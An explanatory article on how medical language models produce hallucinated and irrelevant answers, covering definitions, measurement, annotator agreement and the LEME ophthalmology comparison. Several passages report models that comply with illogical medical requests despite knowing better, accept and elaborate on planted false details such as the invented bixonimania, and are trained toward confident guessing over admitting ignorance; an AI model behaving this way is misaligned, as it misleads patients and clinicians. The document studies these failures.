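# Hallucinated and irrelevant answers from medical language models, and how they are detected

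## How language models answer clinical questions

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained to predict text. It answers a question by generating one word or part of a word at a time, and the answer usually reads as if an educated person had written it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, patients, doctors and medical students have asked such programs about symptoms, drugs, test results and examinations. Some of the answers contain statements that are false or that no source supports, which researchers call hallucinations. Other answers do not address the question.

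More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The figure for January 2026 was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Doctors use these tools too. In 2026, the American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,700 doctors and found that more than 80% use AI professionally, a broad category that includes paperwork (*More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*).

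### One token at a time

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. After "The pressure in the left eye was", tokens for plausible numbers get high probabilities and unrelated words get almost none. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

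A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets nearly the same answer each time. At higher settings, it picks at random, favoring more probable tokens, so repeated answers differ. Several methods for detecting errors depend on that variation.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text while an algorithm adjusts its billions of internal numbers (parameters) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *PMC-LLaMA*, write the quantity to minimise in the standard form:

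L = −Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, and P is the probability the model gave it based on the preceding tokens. The formula doesn't measure truth, so it treats a correct sentence from a textbook the same as a confident mistake in the same style.

Cleaner training text would help, but only up to a point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a pretrained model can be expected to produce errors even if every sentence in its training data is true. Their argument starts from an easier task. Mix true statements with an equal number of random, plausible false ones, and sort them by the model's own probabilities, labelling as valid whatever scores above a threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a floor:

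error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies of text. Both corrections are small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right and when the model has fitted its training text well. In that case, statements the model cannot sort are statements it will get wrong.

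Language models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, because spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences. They are more likely to get a fact wrong when it follows no pattern, as with a person's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and instructed it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all well formed and all wrong. Medicine has many facts like this, such as the result of one small trial or the page number of an article. Models get wording right more easily than facts, so readers can't tell from a well-written answer whether its facts are right.

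Later training could teach a model to output "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help the score. Developers also often train models on people's ratings of answers, which discourages admissions of ignorance because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out, raters often prefer confident, fluent answers.

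### How developers make a medical model

A medical language model is usually a general-purpose model with extra training in two stages. A well-documented example is PMC-LLaMA, which Wu and colleagues built from Meta's open model LLaMA.

The first stage is continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, now on medical text. Wu and colleagues used 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 textbooks. The papers contained over 75 billion tokens and the textbooks about 4 billion, but the training mix was 15 parts textbooks, 4 parts papers and 1 part general text. The team favored textbooks because they thought textbooks carry the fundamentals, and included general text to keep the model from losing its general language ability.

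The second stage, instruction tuning, trains the model on pairs of questions and answers. The formula above now counts only the answer's tokens, so the model learns to respond to a question instead of extending it. The PMC-LLaMA set held 202 million tokens of doctor–patient conversations, exam questions with explanations, and questions drawn from a database of medical terms. Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT write the explanations after giving it the correct option for each question.

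On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 45.5% before this medical training, 48.2% after continued pretraining and 56.4% after both stages. Models without instruction tuning could not follow the instruction to choose an option, so Wu and colleagues first trained them on examination questions to obtain the first two scores.

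A language model that has only been pretrained responds to a question by continuing the text, which may produce an answer, another question or the opening of a research abstract. Gilson, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Language Enhanced Model for Eye (LEME)*, saw this when they tested the pretrained-only version of EYE-Llama, a model for eye medicine. Asked about cataract surgery and LASIK, a laser operation to correct sight, it gave incorrect information and cited studies about training and testing AI models. Instruction-tuned versions came closer to ophthalmologists' written answers to patients, with a word-overlap score of 0.17 or 0.18 compared with 0.13 for the pretrained-only version, but did no better on multiple-choice questions. An irrelevant answer from a pretrained-only model is therefore weak evidence of how the finished model will answer.

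Some developers skip continued pretraining. Gilson and colleagues did so for their ophthalmology model, LEME, because continued pretraining can take hundreds of processors for a gain of around two percentage points. They instead instruction-tuned the general model Llama 2 on about 127,000 examples. Examination scores do not show whether continued pretraining or instruction-tuning reduces hallucination.

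### Adding documents and images

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with text when someone asks a question. Software first indexes a collection of documents by cutting them into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Finally, it gives the model those passages together with the question, and the model generates an answer token by token as before.

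Retrieved passages make tokens that agree with them more probable, but the model can still produce others. If the search fetches a passage about the wrong disease, even a faithful summary of it is a wrong answer. Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore overstate the benefit when they write, in *The Role of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, that grounding answers in trusted literature this way ensures factual accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis also applies to retrieval systems.

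Models that accept images add a separate network called an image encoder. MedGemma, a family of open medical models from Google, includes a version that takes text, images or both and outputs text, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). Software resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels, the encoder turns it into 256 image tokens, and the language model processes these along with the words of the question, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025). The model therefore describes a retina by predicting one token after another, as it does when writing any other text, and the description can mention a haemorrhage that the photograph does not show.

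### Models and products in late 2026

The public mostly uses general assistants. US users of ChatGPT have been able to connect their medical records to it since July 2026, though OpenAI warned when it announced the feature that ChatGPT can still make mistakes. The US government has its own chatbot, America.gov. The physician Céline Gounder asked it 37 health questions and got both right and wrong answers, which she describes in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*.

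Products for clinicians rely heavily on retrieval. According to the investment analysts at Contrary Research, OpenEvidence gives doctors cited answers from medical literature, including the journals NEJM and JAMA. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a version for hospitals that cites peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that clinicians have been able to query patients' charts through this version since September 2026. OpenAI also offers a free ChatGPT for Clinicians. A company spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare for *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* that OpenAI's models train on leading journals in PubMed, the main index of medical papers. This training makes the distinction between general and medical models less clear.

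In November 2026, OpenAI added agents that click through record systems on a clinician's behalf. Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that reviewers rated 99% of the model's actions clinically safe across 325 tasks. The tasks were simulated inbox work in OpenAI's own evaluation, so the figure does not measure how often the model answers clinical questions correctly.

MedGemma 2 is the newest open medical-domain model. Mohta and Golden (2026) announced it on 3 December in *Introducing MedGemma 2* as a base for clinical tools on servers or offline devices. Its small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor, according to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026). PMC-LLaMA scored 56.4% in 2023, and much of the research on hallucination in medical models concerns systems of that generation.

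### Four kinds of clinical question

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score. In an example given by Wu and colleagues, a 56-year-old man has high blood pressure, fatigue, muscle cramps, low potassium and a bicarbonate level of 33, and the model must choose the underlying cause from four options. PMC-LLaMA chose the correct one, an excess of the hormone aldosterone, so an accuracy score counts its answer as fully right. But its explanation described the bicarbonate as low, when 33 is above the normal range, and referred to the man's blood pressure worsening after dexamethasone, a drug not mentioned in the question.

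Patients ask questions in free text, without answer options, and often raise several concerns at once. A teenage girl wrote that she had about eight urinary infections a year and had developed allergies to all antibiotics. PMC-LLaMA recommended a urine culture and then "appropriate antibiotics". This reply is more specific than ChatGPT's, as Wu and colleagues say, but it does not address the allergies that prompted her question. ChatGPT gave a vaguer list that mentioned the allergies and included treatments other than antibiotics.

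A model asked about one patient's record is given the record with the question. Gilson and colleagues gave three models 27 notes from the Yale eye clinic and asked, among other things, what the slit lamp examination (viewing the eye through a microscope with a narrow beam of light) had shown. A grader can check that answer against the note. Gilson and colleagues also asked what course to expect after the treatment. The note may not contain that answer, so the grader needs medical knowledge to judge it.

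An image question might show a photograph of the retina and ask which disease is present. The model may choose from a list of diagnoses or describe the findings in its own words, and a free description leaves more room for invented detail.

Research has covered some tasks more than others. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 187 studies published up to November 2024. Of these, 86 tested models on medical queries and 41 on standardised examinations. Only 19 used images, although ophthalmology depends on them, and 45 used data from real patients. Almost all (176) reported accuracy, while 5 examined whether a model's confidence matched its correctness.

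### Measuring an error detector

A detector is any method that scores how suspect each answer is and flags the answers above a threshold. Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags. Specificity is the share of correct answers that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which matters most to whoever reviews them.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The detector flags 80 wrong answers and 90 correct ones, so its positive predictive value, the share of flagged answers that are wrong, is 47%. If a better model gets only 20 of the 1,000 wrong, the same detector flags 16 wrong answers and 98 correct ones, and its positive predictive value falls to 14%.

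Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity, so researchers often report a measure that needs no threshold. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because the measure compares one wrong answer with one correct answer, it does not depend on how common errors are. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

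## What counts as a hallucination in a clinical answer

A hallucination is generated text that sounds plausible but is wrong. Researchers differ on what makes it wrong and on whether the error has to matter to a patient, and these choices can greatly change the measured rate. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) found hallucinations in 90% of 500 answers about orthodontics when they counted any unsupported content, and in 13% when they counted only content that could change a patient's treatment.

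### Medical knowledge or the material provided

Under the factuality definition, a hallucination is a statement that conflicts with established medical knowledge. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of language models for healthcare, uses a version of this definition, describing hallucinations as fluent, plausible clinical outputs that a model generates confidently and that are factually incorrect. It also mentions "unverifiable" outputs, but a claim that nobody can trace to a source may still be true. Allaf and Ozcan's software flagged 53 answers for figures without a verified source. When the two orthodontists checked these answers, they found a wrong figure in 9 and acceptable but unsourced figures in 36, and could not settle the other 8.

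The faithfulness definition compares an answer with the material the model received, such as a patient's record or a retrieved article. In *VeriFact* (2025), for example, clinicians labelled each statement about a patient as Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed by the patient's record.

An answer can pass the test of faithfulness and fail that of factuality, or the reverse. If a note records a pressure of 28 in the left eye and a model answers that it was 18, the answer is unfaithful, although it contradicts no general medical knowledge. If a retrieved web page claims that eye drops dissolve cataracts and the model repeats this, the answer is faithful but false. A model summarising the note might also add that high pressure can damage the optic nerve, which is true but does not appear in the note. When a patient asks a general question and the model has no source text, only factuality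 applies.

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, covers both kinds of conflict. The first version, from March 2025, counts any misleading medical content as a hallucination. Its categories include factual errors, conflicts with the input, obsolete guidelines, invented sources and faulty reasoning. This definition is very broad, since even a true statement can mislead. The revised definition is narrower and requires the output to be factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or unsupported by authoritative clinical evidence, in a way that could alter a clinical decision.

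Some definitions also require the model to sound confident. For *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a general contest in detecting hallucinations, annotators counted an invented claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact, and treated a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty as an ordinary error. This distinction is reasonable because a hedge gives readers a reason to check the answer. Excluding hedged answers may make little difference to the count, however. Allaf and Ozcan's main rule excluded hedged descriptions of treatment protocols that do not exist, and when they dropped the exclusion, the share of answers that could change treatment rose only from 13.0% to 14.4%.

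None of these definitions is designed to cover an answer that leaves out necessary information, or one that is true but does not address the question. Researchers measure those faults separately.

### Whether the error must be able to cause harm

The argument for including harm in the definition is that some unsupported statements have worse consequences than others when a clinician acts on them. A made-up reference makes sound advice harder to check, while a made-up treatment protocol can change how a clinician treats the patient. Studies usually count each as one hallucination. Allaf and Ozcan object that the total then mostly reflects how a model cites sources.

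Five general-purpose models answered 100 questions. The share of answers with any hallucination ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3. The share with hallucinations that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed reliably on this second measure after adjustment for the number of comparisons. A clinic that chose a model by the overall rate would largely be choosing by how the models cite sources. The difference on the second measure could still be real, since a study of this size had only a 56% chance of detecting it. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the study was a stress test in which 45 of the questions contained something made up, such as a nonexistent brace system listed among real ones.

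One argument against including harm in the definition is that somebody has to judge which errors could change a clinical decision. Allaf and Ozcan made that judgment themselves, category by category, and no outside clinician rated the individual answers. They classed an invented dental appliance as a waste of the clinician's time, though they concede that a clinician who chose it over a suitable device would have made a clinical error. They tried six ways of separating consequential answers from the rest, and the share counted as consequential ranged from 11% to 44%.

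An error that looks harmless can also do damage later. An invented reference leaves the reader with no way to check the advice, and a small diagnostic inaccuracy can affect the next decision. Kim and colleagues point out that experts are more likely than laypeople to notice a subtle mistake, so the risk depends largely on who reads the answer. A detector usually has only the text, which doesn't show who will read it or what they will do.

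If an error must be potentially harmful to count as a hallucination, nobody can use the count to learn how often invented content is harmful. Allaf and Ozcan had a similar problem with hedging. Among answers to the questions that contained something made up, content that could change treatment appeared in 1 of 50 hedged answers and 59 of 175 unhedged ones. But the rule for invented protocols had excluded hedged answers from the start, so this gap is weaker evidence than it looks that hedged answers are safer. For wrong figures, to which the rule did not apply, hedging made no detectable difference, although there were only seven such errors.

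It is therefore better to define a hallucination by its content and record its severity separately, as Allaf and Ozcan do when they report both rates. Researchers can also measure harmful advice directly, but this differs from measuring hallucinations because a choice can be harmful without containing a false statement. Researchers led by Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave 20 models prepared clinical instructions and counted potentially harmful choices. Brief safety reminders lowered the rate of such choices from 16.6% to 10.1%, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*.

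### Five hard cases

The definitions give different results when a source is false, out of date or disputed. In the table, "yes" means the answer counts as a hallucination. The last column uses the narrower definition, which only includes errors that could alter a clinical decision.

| Case | Factuality | Faithfulness | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented disease from a planted preprint | Yes | No, if the model received the preprint and repeats it | Yes, if someone could act on it |
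| A made-up detail in the question | Yes, if the model accepts it | No for repeating it, yes for adding to it | Only if the detail bears on care |
| A superseded guideline threshold | Yes, by the current guideline | No, if the model received the old guideline | Only for some patients |
| A right answer with an invented reason | Yes, for the reason | Yes, if the reason conflicts with the case or adds to it | Usually no |
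| A firm answer where experts disagree | Only if it claims the matter is settled | No, if it matches the document provided | Only if a false claim of certainty could affect the choice |

Bixonimania is a fake eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented to see whether language models would filter out false information, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In early 2024 they posted two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers released before peer review. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements mention the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

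In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the condition. Some of the chatbots' answers were to questions that mentioned discolored eyelids but didn't name bixonimania. Some scientists also cited the preprints.

These answers were false, so they were hallucinations under the factuality definition. Whether they were unfaithful depends on how the preprints reached the model. If the software retrieved a preprint and the model summarised it, the answer agreed with its source, and a detector that only compares answers with sources would pass it. But an answer that presented the disease as real could match the retrieved passage and still contradict the paper's own statement that it was made up. If the model learned about the disease from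 its training data, there is no particular document to compare the answer with. The answers could also meet the narrower definition, because sore, itchy eyes have real causes, such as infection, and a patient who blames a screen may leave the real cause untreated.

Other experiments put the false information in the question. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai used 300 short patient cases written by doctors, each with one made-up detail, such as a disease, symptom or test. They gave the cases to six models, first without guidance and then with a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate, as Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes. An answer counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It did not count if it expressed uncertainty, flagged the detail as possibly wrong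 or left it out.

Without the warning, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025). The warning lowered the average rate by a third, from 66% to 44%, although one of the researchers described the errors as cut "nearly in half". The rate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, fell from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature setting made no real difference, probably because the made-up term is already in the prompt, so tokens that go along with it are likely at any temperature.

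A model that only repeats the made-up detail is faithful to the case. One that also explains the nonexistent disease adds claims with no basis in the case, so it is unfaithful as well as wrong. Omar and colleagues count both as hallucinations. They count an answer that doesn't mention the detail as a success, although a doctor would want to know about an error in their notes.

Not all such errors come from a lack of knowledge. *When helpfulness backfires* describes models that comply with illogical medical requests even when they have the information to recognise the mistake. A model could therefore score well on an examination and still accept a false premise.

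Allaf and Ozcan's results support the same conclusion. Content that could change treatment appeared in 27% of answers to questions containing a made-up item and in 2% of answers to the rest. Part of that gap arises because they checked for invented protocols only in answers to the questions with a made-up item. Comparing the two ways they included the item is more informative. The rate was 25% when it was a detail in a realistic question and 29% when it was the subject of the question.

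Omar's team later added false recommendations to real hospital discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*. Mount Sinai puts the study's size at nine models and more than a million prompts, while *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. An answer about such a note is accurate if it only reports that the note advises cold milk, but it is a hallucination if it gives that false advice directly, even though the advice comes from the note.

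Guidelines can change after a model's training data is collected. In 2017, US cardiology societies lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. If a model still gives an American doctor the old figure, Kim and colleagues would count the answer as a hallucination, because their categories include reliance on obsolete guidelines. If the hospital's software had supplied the old guideline, the answer would be faithful to its source, and the fault would lie in the document collection. Under the narrower definition, the result depends on the patient, because the old threshold changes the diagnosis for someone at 135/85 but not for someone at 170/100.

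A test of factuality must specify the date, and sometimes the place, for which an answer is judged. The European Society of Cardiology kept 140/90 as its threshold for hypertension in its 2024 guideline, so an answer that gives this threshold can be correct in Europe but wrong in the United States.

A model can give the right answer with an invented reason, as PMC-LLaMA did in the case of the man with low potassium. It misread the bicarbonate level, which is a factual error, and brought in a drug that the question didn't mention, which is unfaithful to the question. Under the narrower definition, the answer probably doesn't count as a hallucination because the diagnosis was right, though a student reading it would learn something false.

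*Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 scored higher than the average senior trainee on an orthopaedic examination but invented or misrepresented a third of its references, in both correct and incorrect answers. *ClinHallu* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about medical images, scores the final answer separately from errors in reading the image, in medical knowledge and in reasoning. It can therefore detect a faulty explanation even when the diagnosis is correct.

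Where experts disagree, an answer has no settled knowledge to contradict. Allaf and Ozcan accepted any figure within the range that orthodontists still debate, but rejected a single universal figure for a quantity that varies between populations. Their approach suggests a sensible rule for disputed questions: an answer can take a side without hallucinating, but it makes a false statement about the evidence if it presents that side as settled. A faithfulness test avoids the dispute because it checks only whether the answer matches the guideline provided, whichever side the guideline takes.

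### The dispute over the word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, such as a voice. For language models, some writers prefer "confabulation", after the false memories that some patients with brain damage report without meaning to deceive. Kim and colleagues use the two words interchangeably. Jennifer Goldsack, head of the Digital Medicine Society, called AI hallucinations the "tech equivalent of bullshit", according to Cohere Health's *AI Hallucinations*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, which suits a program whose basic training does not measure truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly argues that the training reward produces confident falsehoods, so treating them as anomalies is misleading. But "bullshit" and "liar" suggest an attitude to the truth, which a program may not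 have. "Confabulation" suggests a gap in memory, so it fits badly when a model accepts a false premise despite having the information to reject it. "Hallucination" is no more accurate, but most researchers use it, and a reader who searches for another term will miss much of their work.

### Counting claims or counting answers

Even with an agreed definition, the rate depends on what researchers count. Suppose an answer contains n separate claims, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the answer contains at least one error is:

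1 − pⁿ

If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. The same model then has an error rate of 3% per claim and 46% per answer. The rate per answer would be 14% with 5 claims and 70% with 40. For 95% of the 20-claim answers to be free of errors, each claim would have to be right 99.7% of the time.

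Real errors are not independent, because a model that gets the diagnosis wrong will probably get the treatment wrong too. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and 60 of the 2,000 claims (3%) are wrong. The number of answers with an error could be anywhere from 3, if the wrong claims fill whole answers, to 60, if each one falls in a different answer. A claim-level error rate therefore can't be converted into an answer-level rate without knowing how the errors cluster.

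Each way of counting also favors a certain style of answer. Answer-level counting favors short answers, because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. Allaf and Ozcan counted this way, so an answer with one untraceable reference scored the same as an answer with ten. Llama 3.3 gave an average of 10.8 references per answer and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, which helps explain why all of Llama's answers contained a hallucination. Claim-level counting favors padded answers, because adding a safe remark, such as that glaucoma is an eye disease, lowers the rate without removing any error.

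A patient who acts on a whole answer needs to know how often answers contain an error, while someone correcting the answer needs to know which claim is wrong. A study is useful to both if it reports the error rates per answer and per claim, along with the average number of claims per answer.

When several people grade each answer, the hallucination rate also depends on how their ratings are combined. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* (Dinç, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), four specialists reviewed GPT-5's treatment recommendations for 60 cancer cases. They flagged a hallucination in 24 of the 240 ratings, or 10%. Each flag was for a different case, so the share of cases with a hallucination was 40% if one flag was enough and zero if a majority had to agree.

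### How well annotators agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the radiation oncology study, kappa for hallucinations was −0.11, slightly worse than chance. All four doctors agreed on the 36 cases without a flag. In each of the other 24, one doctor flagged a hallucination and the other three did not, so only half of the possible pairs of doctors agreed. Across all 60 cases, pairs of doctors therefore agreed 80% of the time. If each doctor had flagged 10% of cases at random, pairs would have agreed 82% of the time, and about three cases would have received two or more flags, but none did.

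The doctors also agreed little on whether a recommendation was correct (kappa 0.08) or comprehensive (kappa −0.02). This is probably partly because Dinç and colleagues had chosen complex cases without a single established standard of care.

Agreement is much higher when annotators have a fixed answer to check against. In *Halluscoring 2026*, two annotators compared answers with verified ones and reached a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98. In *ClinHallu*, two people with medical backgrounds reached 0.92 on whether the final answer was correct and 0.82 to 0.86 on the separate kinds of hallucination. These studies used different tasks and annotators from the radiation oncology study, so the definition alone does not explain the gap in agreement.

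Annotators also agree more often when they judge smaller units of text. In *VeriFact*, clinicians checked statements from summaries against patients' records. On summaries written by a language model, they agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. On text written by people, they agreed on 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences. A sentence can combine a supported claim with an unsupported one, so the annotator has to decide which matters more.

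Most of the remaining disagreement in *VeriFact* involved the labels Not Supported and Not Addressed. For statements that at least one clinician gave either label, agreement was 31% to 51%, compared with 66% to 89% for Supported. If an answer claims that a patient has never smoked and the record does not mention smoking, one clinician may treat the claim as unsupported and another as absent from the record. Similarly, Allaf and Ozcan agreed on which of the 53 flagged answers contained a wrong figure, but disagreed in five cases over whether a figure was acceptable without a source or impossible to settle.

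Some disagreement between annotators comes from carelessness. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of how experts resolve conflicting labels on medical answers, suggests that some also comes from the judgement, knowledge and evidence that fact-checking requires, but its method cannot separate these differences from mistakes caused by fatigue or misplaced clicks. The distinction matters when testing an error detector. A second look can correct a misplaced click, but if two competent doctors still disagree after checking the evidence, a detector whose output matches one doctor's label will count as wrong by the other's.

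## Irrelevant answers and how relevance is measured

An answer is relevant if it addresses the question, and a true answer can fail to do that. For example, a patient who asks what to do about a dark curtain across one eye may have a detached retina, which needs urgent treatment. If a chatbot replies with an accurate explanation of floaters, the patient may wait too long to see a doctor. A fact-checker would find no errors in this reply, so relevance has to be measured separately.

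### Truth and relevance

A patient asked on the American Academy of Ophthalmology's forum whether cataract surgery and LASIK can be performed at the same time. The ophthalmologist who answered advised against it and said that patients should wait at least a month after cataract surgery before having LASIK. The table gives four possible replies to the patient's question.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
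|---|---|---|
| True | "No. Any LASIK should wait at least a month after the cataract surgery." | "Cataract surgery replaces the eye's cloudy lens with an artificial one." |
| False | "Yes, a surgeon can do both at the same time." | "Eye drops can dissolve a cataract." |

A long answer can contain statements from several cells. Relevance is also a matter of degree. When the teenager with allergies to all antibiotics asked about her urinary infections, PMC-LLaMA's advice to take "appropriate antibiotics" addressed the infections but did not account for her allergies. That answer is partly irrelevant and also has an omission.

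Researchers disagree about whether an irrelevant answer is a hallucination. *Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) defines clinical hallucinations as fluent outputs that are "factually incorrect, incomplete, or irrelevant". Under the revised definition by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, an output must be incorrect, inconsistent or unsupported, so the accurate but irrelevant reply about floaters does not count as a hallucination.

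The broad definition makes detectors harder to judge. Suppose a study finds 100 hallucinations, and 30 of them are true but irrelevant. A detector that only checks facts can catch at most 70. A developer who sees only the total also can't tell whether the model needs better knowledge or needs to follow questions more closely. Under the narrow definition, a model could reach a low hallucination rate by giving safe, true statements that help nobody. The narrow definition is still the better choice if researchers also report relevance, because developers can then see which problem to fix.

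### The LEME study

Ophthalmology models in 2024 sometimes gave obviously irrelevant answers. Gilson and colleagues compared their own model, LEME, with eight others: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, EYE-Llama, and the medical models PMC-LLaMA and Meditron. They used standard instructions and set the temperature to zero.

Four of the tasks resembled LEME's training data: finishing an abstract, filling in blanks, choosing an option and giving a short answer. The other four, which were new to it, included 76 patient questions from the Academy's forum, 260 multiple-choice questions from the Academy's trainee course, and two tasks based on the 27 Yale clinic notes. For the patient questions, software measured how much each answer's wording overlapped with the ophthalmologist's reply, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

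| Model | Patient questions (word overlap, 0 to 1) | Course questions (share correct) |
|---|---|---|
| LEME | 0.19 | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.17 | 42% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.16 | 23% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.14 | 32% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.15 | 34% |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.16 | 13% |
| Meditron | 0.13 | 41% |
| EYE-Llama (pretrained only) | 0.13 | 28% |

PMC-LLaMA scored 13% on the course questions and 8% on the multiple-choice questions from study materials, below the 25% or so expected from random guessing among four options. Scores that low suggest that it often failed to choose an option at all, which is more a failure to do the task than a lack of knowledge.

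Only LEME, the largest Llama 2 model and EYE-Llama were tested on the tasks with patient notes, because experts had to grade the answers by hand. Confidentiality was another reason to exclude GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two ophthalmologists, who did not know which model wrote each answer, rated correctness, completeness and readability from 1 to 5. On questions about the notes, LEME averaged 4.43 for correctness and 4.24 for completeness, compared with 3.09 and 3.06 for Llama 2 and 2.93 and 2.63 for EYE-Llama.

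There was no scale for relevance, so the raters had to score irrelevant answers on the other three scales. Given the note of a patient with a detached retina, Llama 2 repeated all four questions without answering them. This response scored 1 out of 5 for correctness, although it contained no false statements. Asked to summarise the same note in one line, EYE-Llama copied long stretches of it and scored 4 for correctness.

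When asked what the slit lamp examination had shown in a patient with raised eye pressure, LEME reported thinning of the nerve fibre layer. This finding was in the note, but it came from optical coherence tomography, a scan done with a different instrument, and LEME wrongly presented it as a slit lamp result. Such an answer can easily pass as relevant because it reuses the question's words. The ophthalmologists gave LEME's four answers about this patient an average of 5 for correctness.

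### What the irrelevant answers contained

The supplement to *LEME*, the team's follow-up paper (Kim, Ai and colleagues, 2024), prints some of the answers. When asked about cataract surgery and LASIK, PMC-LLaMA, Meditron and EYE-Llama all replied that a surgeon could perform both at the same time. PMC-LLaMA then added a line in which the user thanked it. EYE-Llama then described a dataset of 1,000 questions from an online forum, how to split it into training and testing sets, and two programming libraries for training models. Gilson and colleagues describe EYE-Llama's addition as a reference to irrelevant studies, but the printed answer names no study.

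PMC-LLaMA struggled to follow instructions. When asked to fill in missing drug names in a line about capillary haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, its answer was that the task was to help an "operator" or to act as a "coprocessor". When asked to finish an abstract about retinal surgery, it generated an instruction to type "See the abstract" in a column for remarks.

Meditron often added unrelated text after its answer. It filled in suitable drugs for the haemangioma, then began an abstract about a hormone trial in twin pregnancies. It also correctly named the most common cause of central vision loss in birdshot retinochoroidopathy, a rare inflammation of the eye, then added a case report about a woman with abdominal pain. Gilson and colleagues call such additions hallucinated, but if Meditron was reproducing a real abstract, the text was true but irrelevant.

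These failures are examples, and nobody counted them. The supplement shows each model's answer to one question per task, plus answers about three patient notes, so readers can't tell from it how often a model gave off-topic answers.

EYE-Llama was also at a disadvantage because the main comparison used the version that had only been pretrained. The two fine-tuned versions gave patients answers that overlapped more with the ophthalmologists' wording. The first was trained on 20,000 medical question-answer pairs, and the second on a further 15,000 generated by ChatGPT. On the course questions, they scored 21% and 24%, below the pretrained version's 28%. On 780 eye questions from another examination set, MedMCQA, they scored 35% and 39%, compared with 34% for the pretrained version and 47% for LEME.

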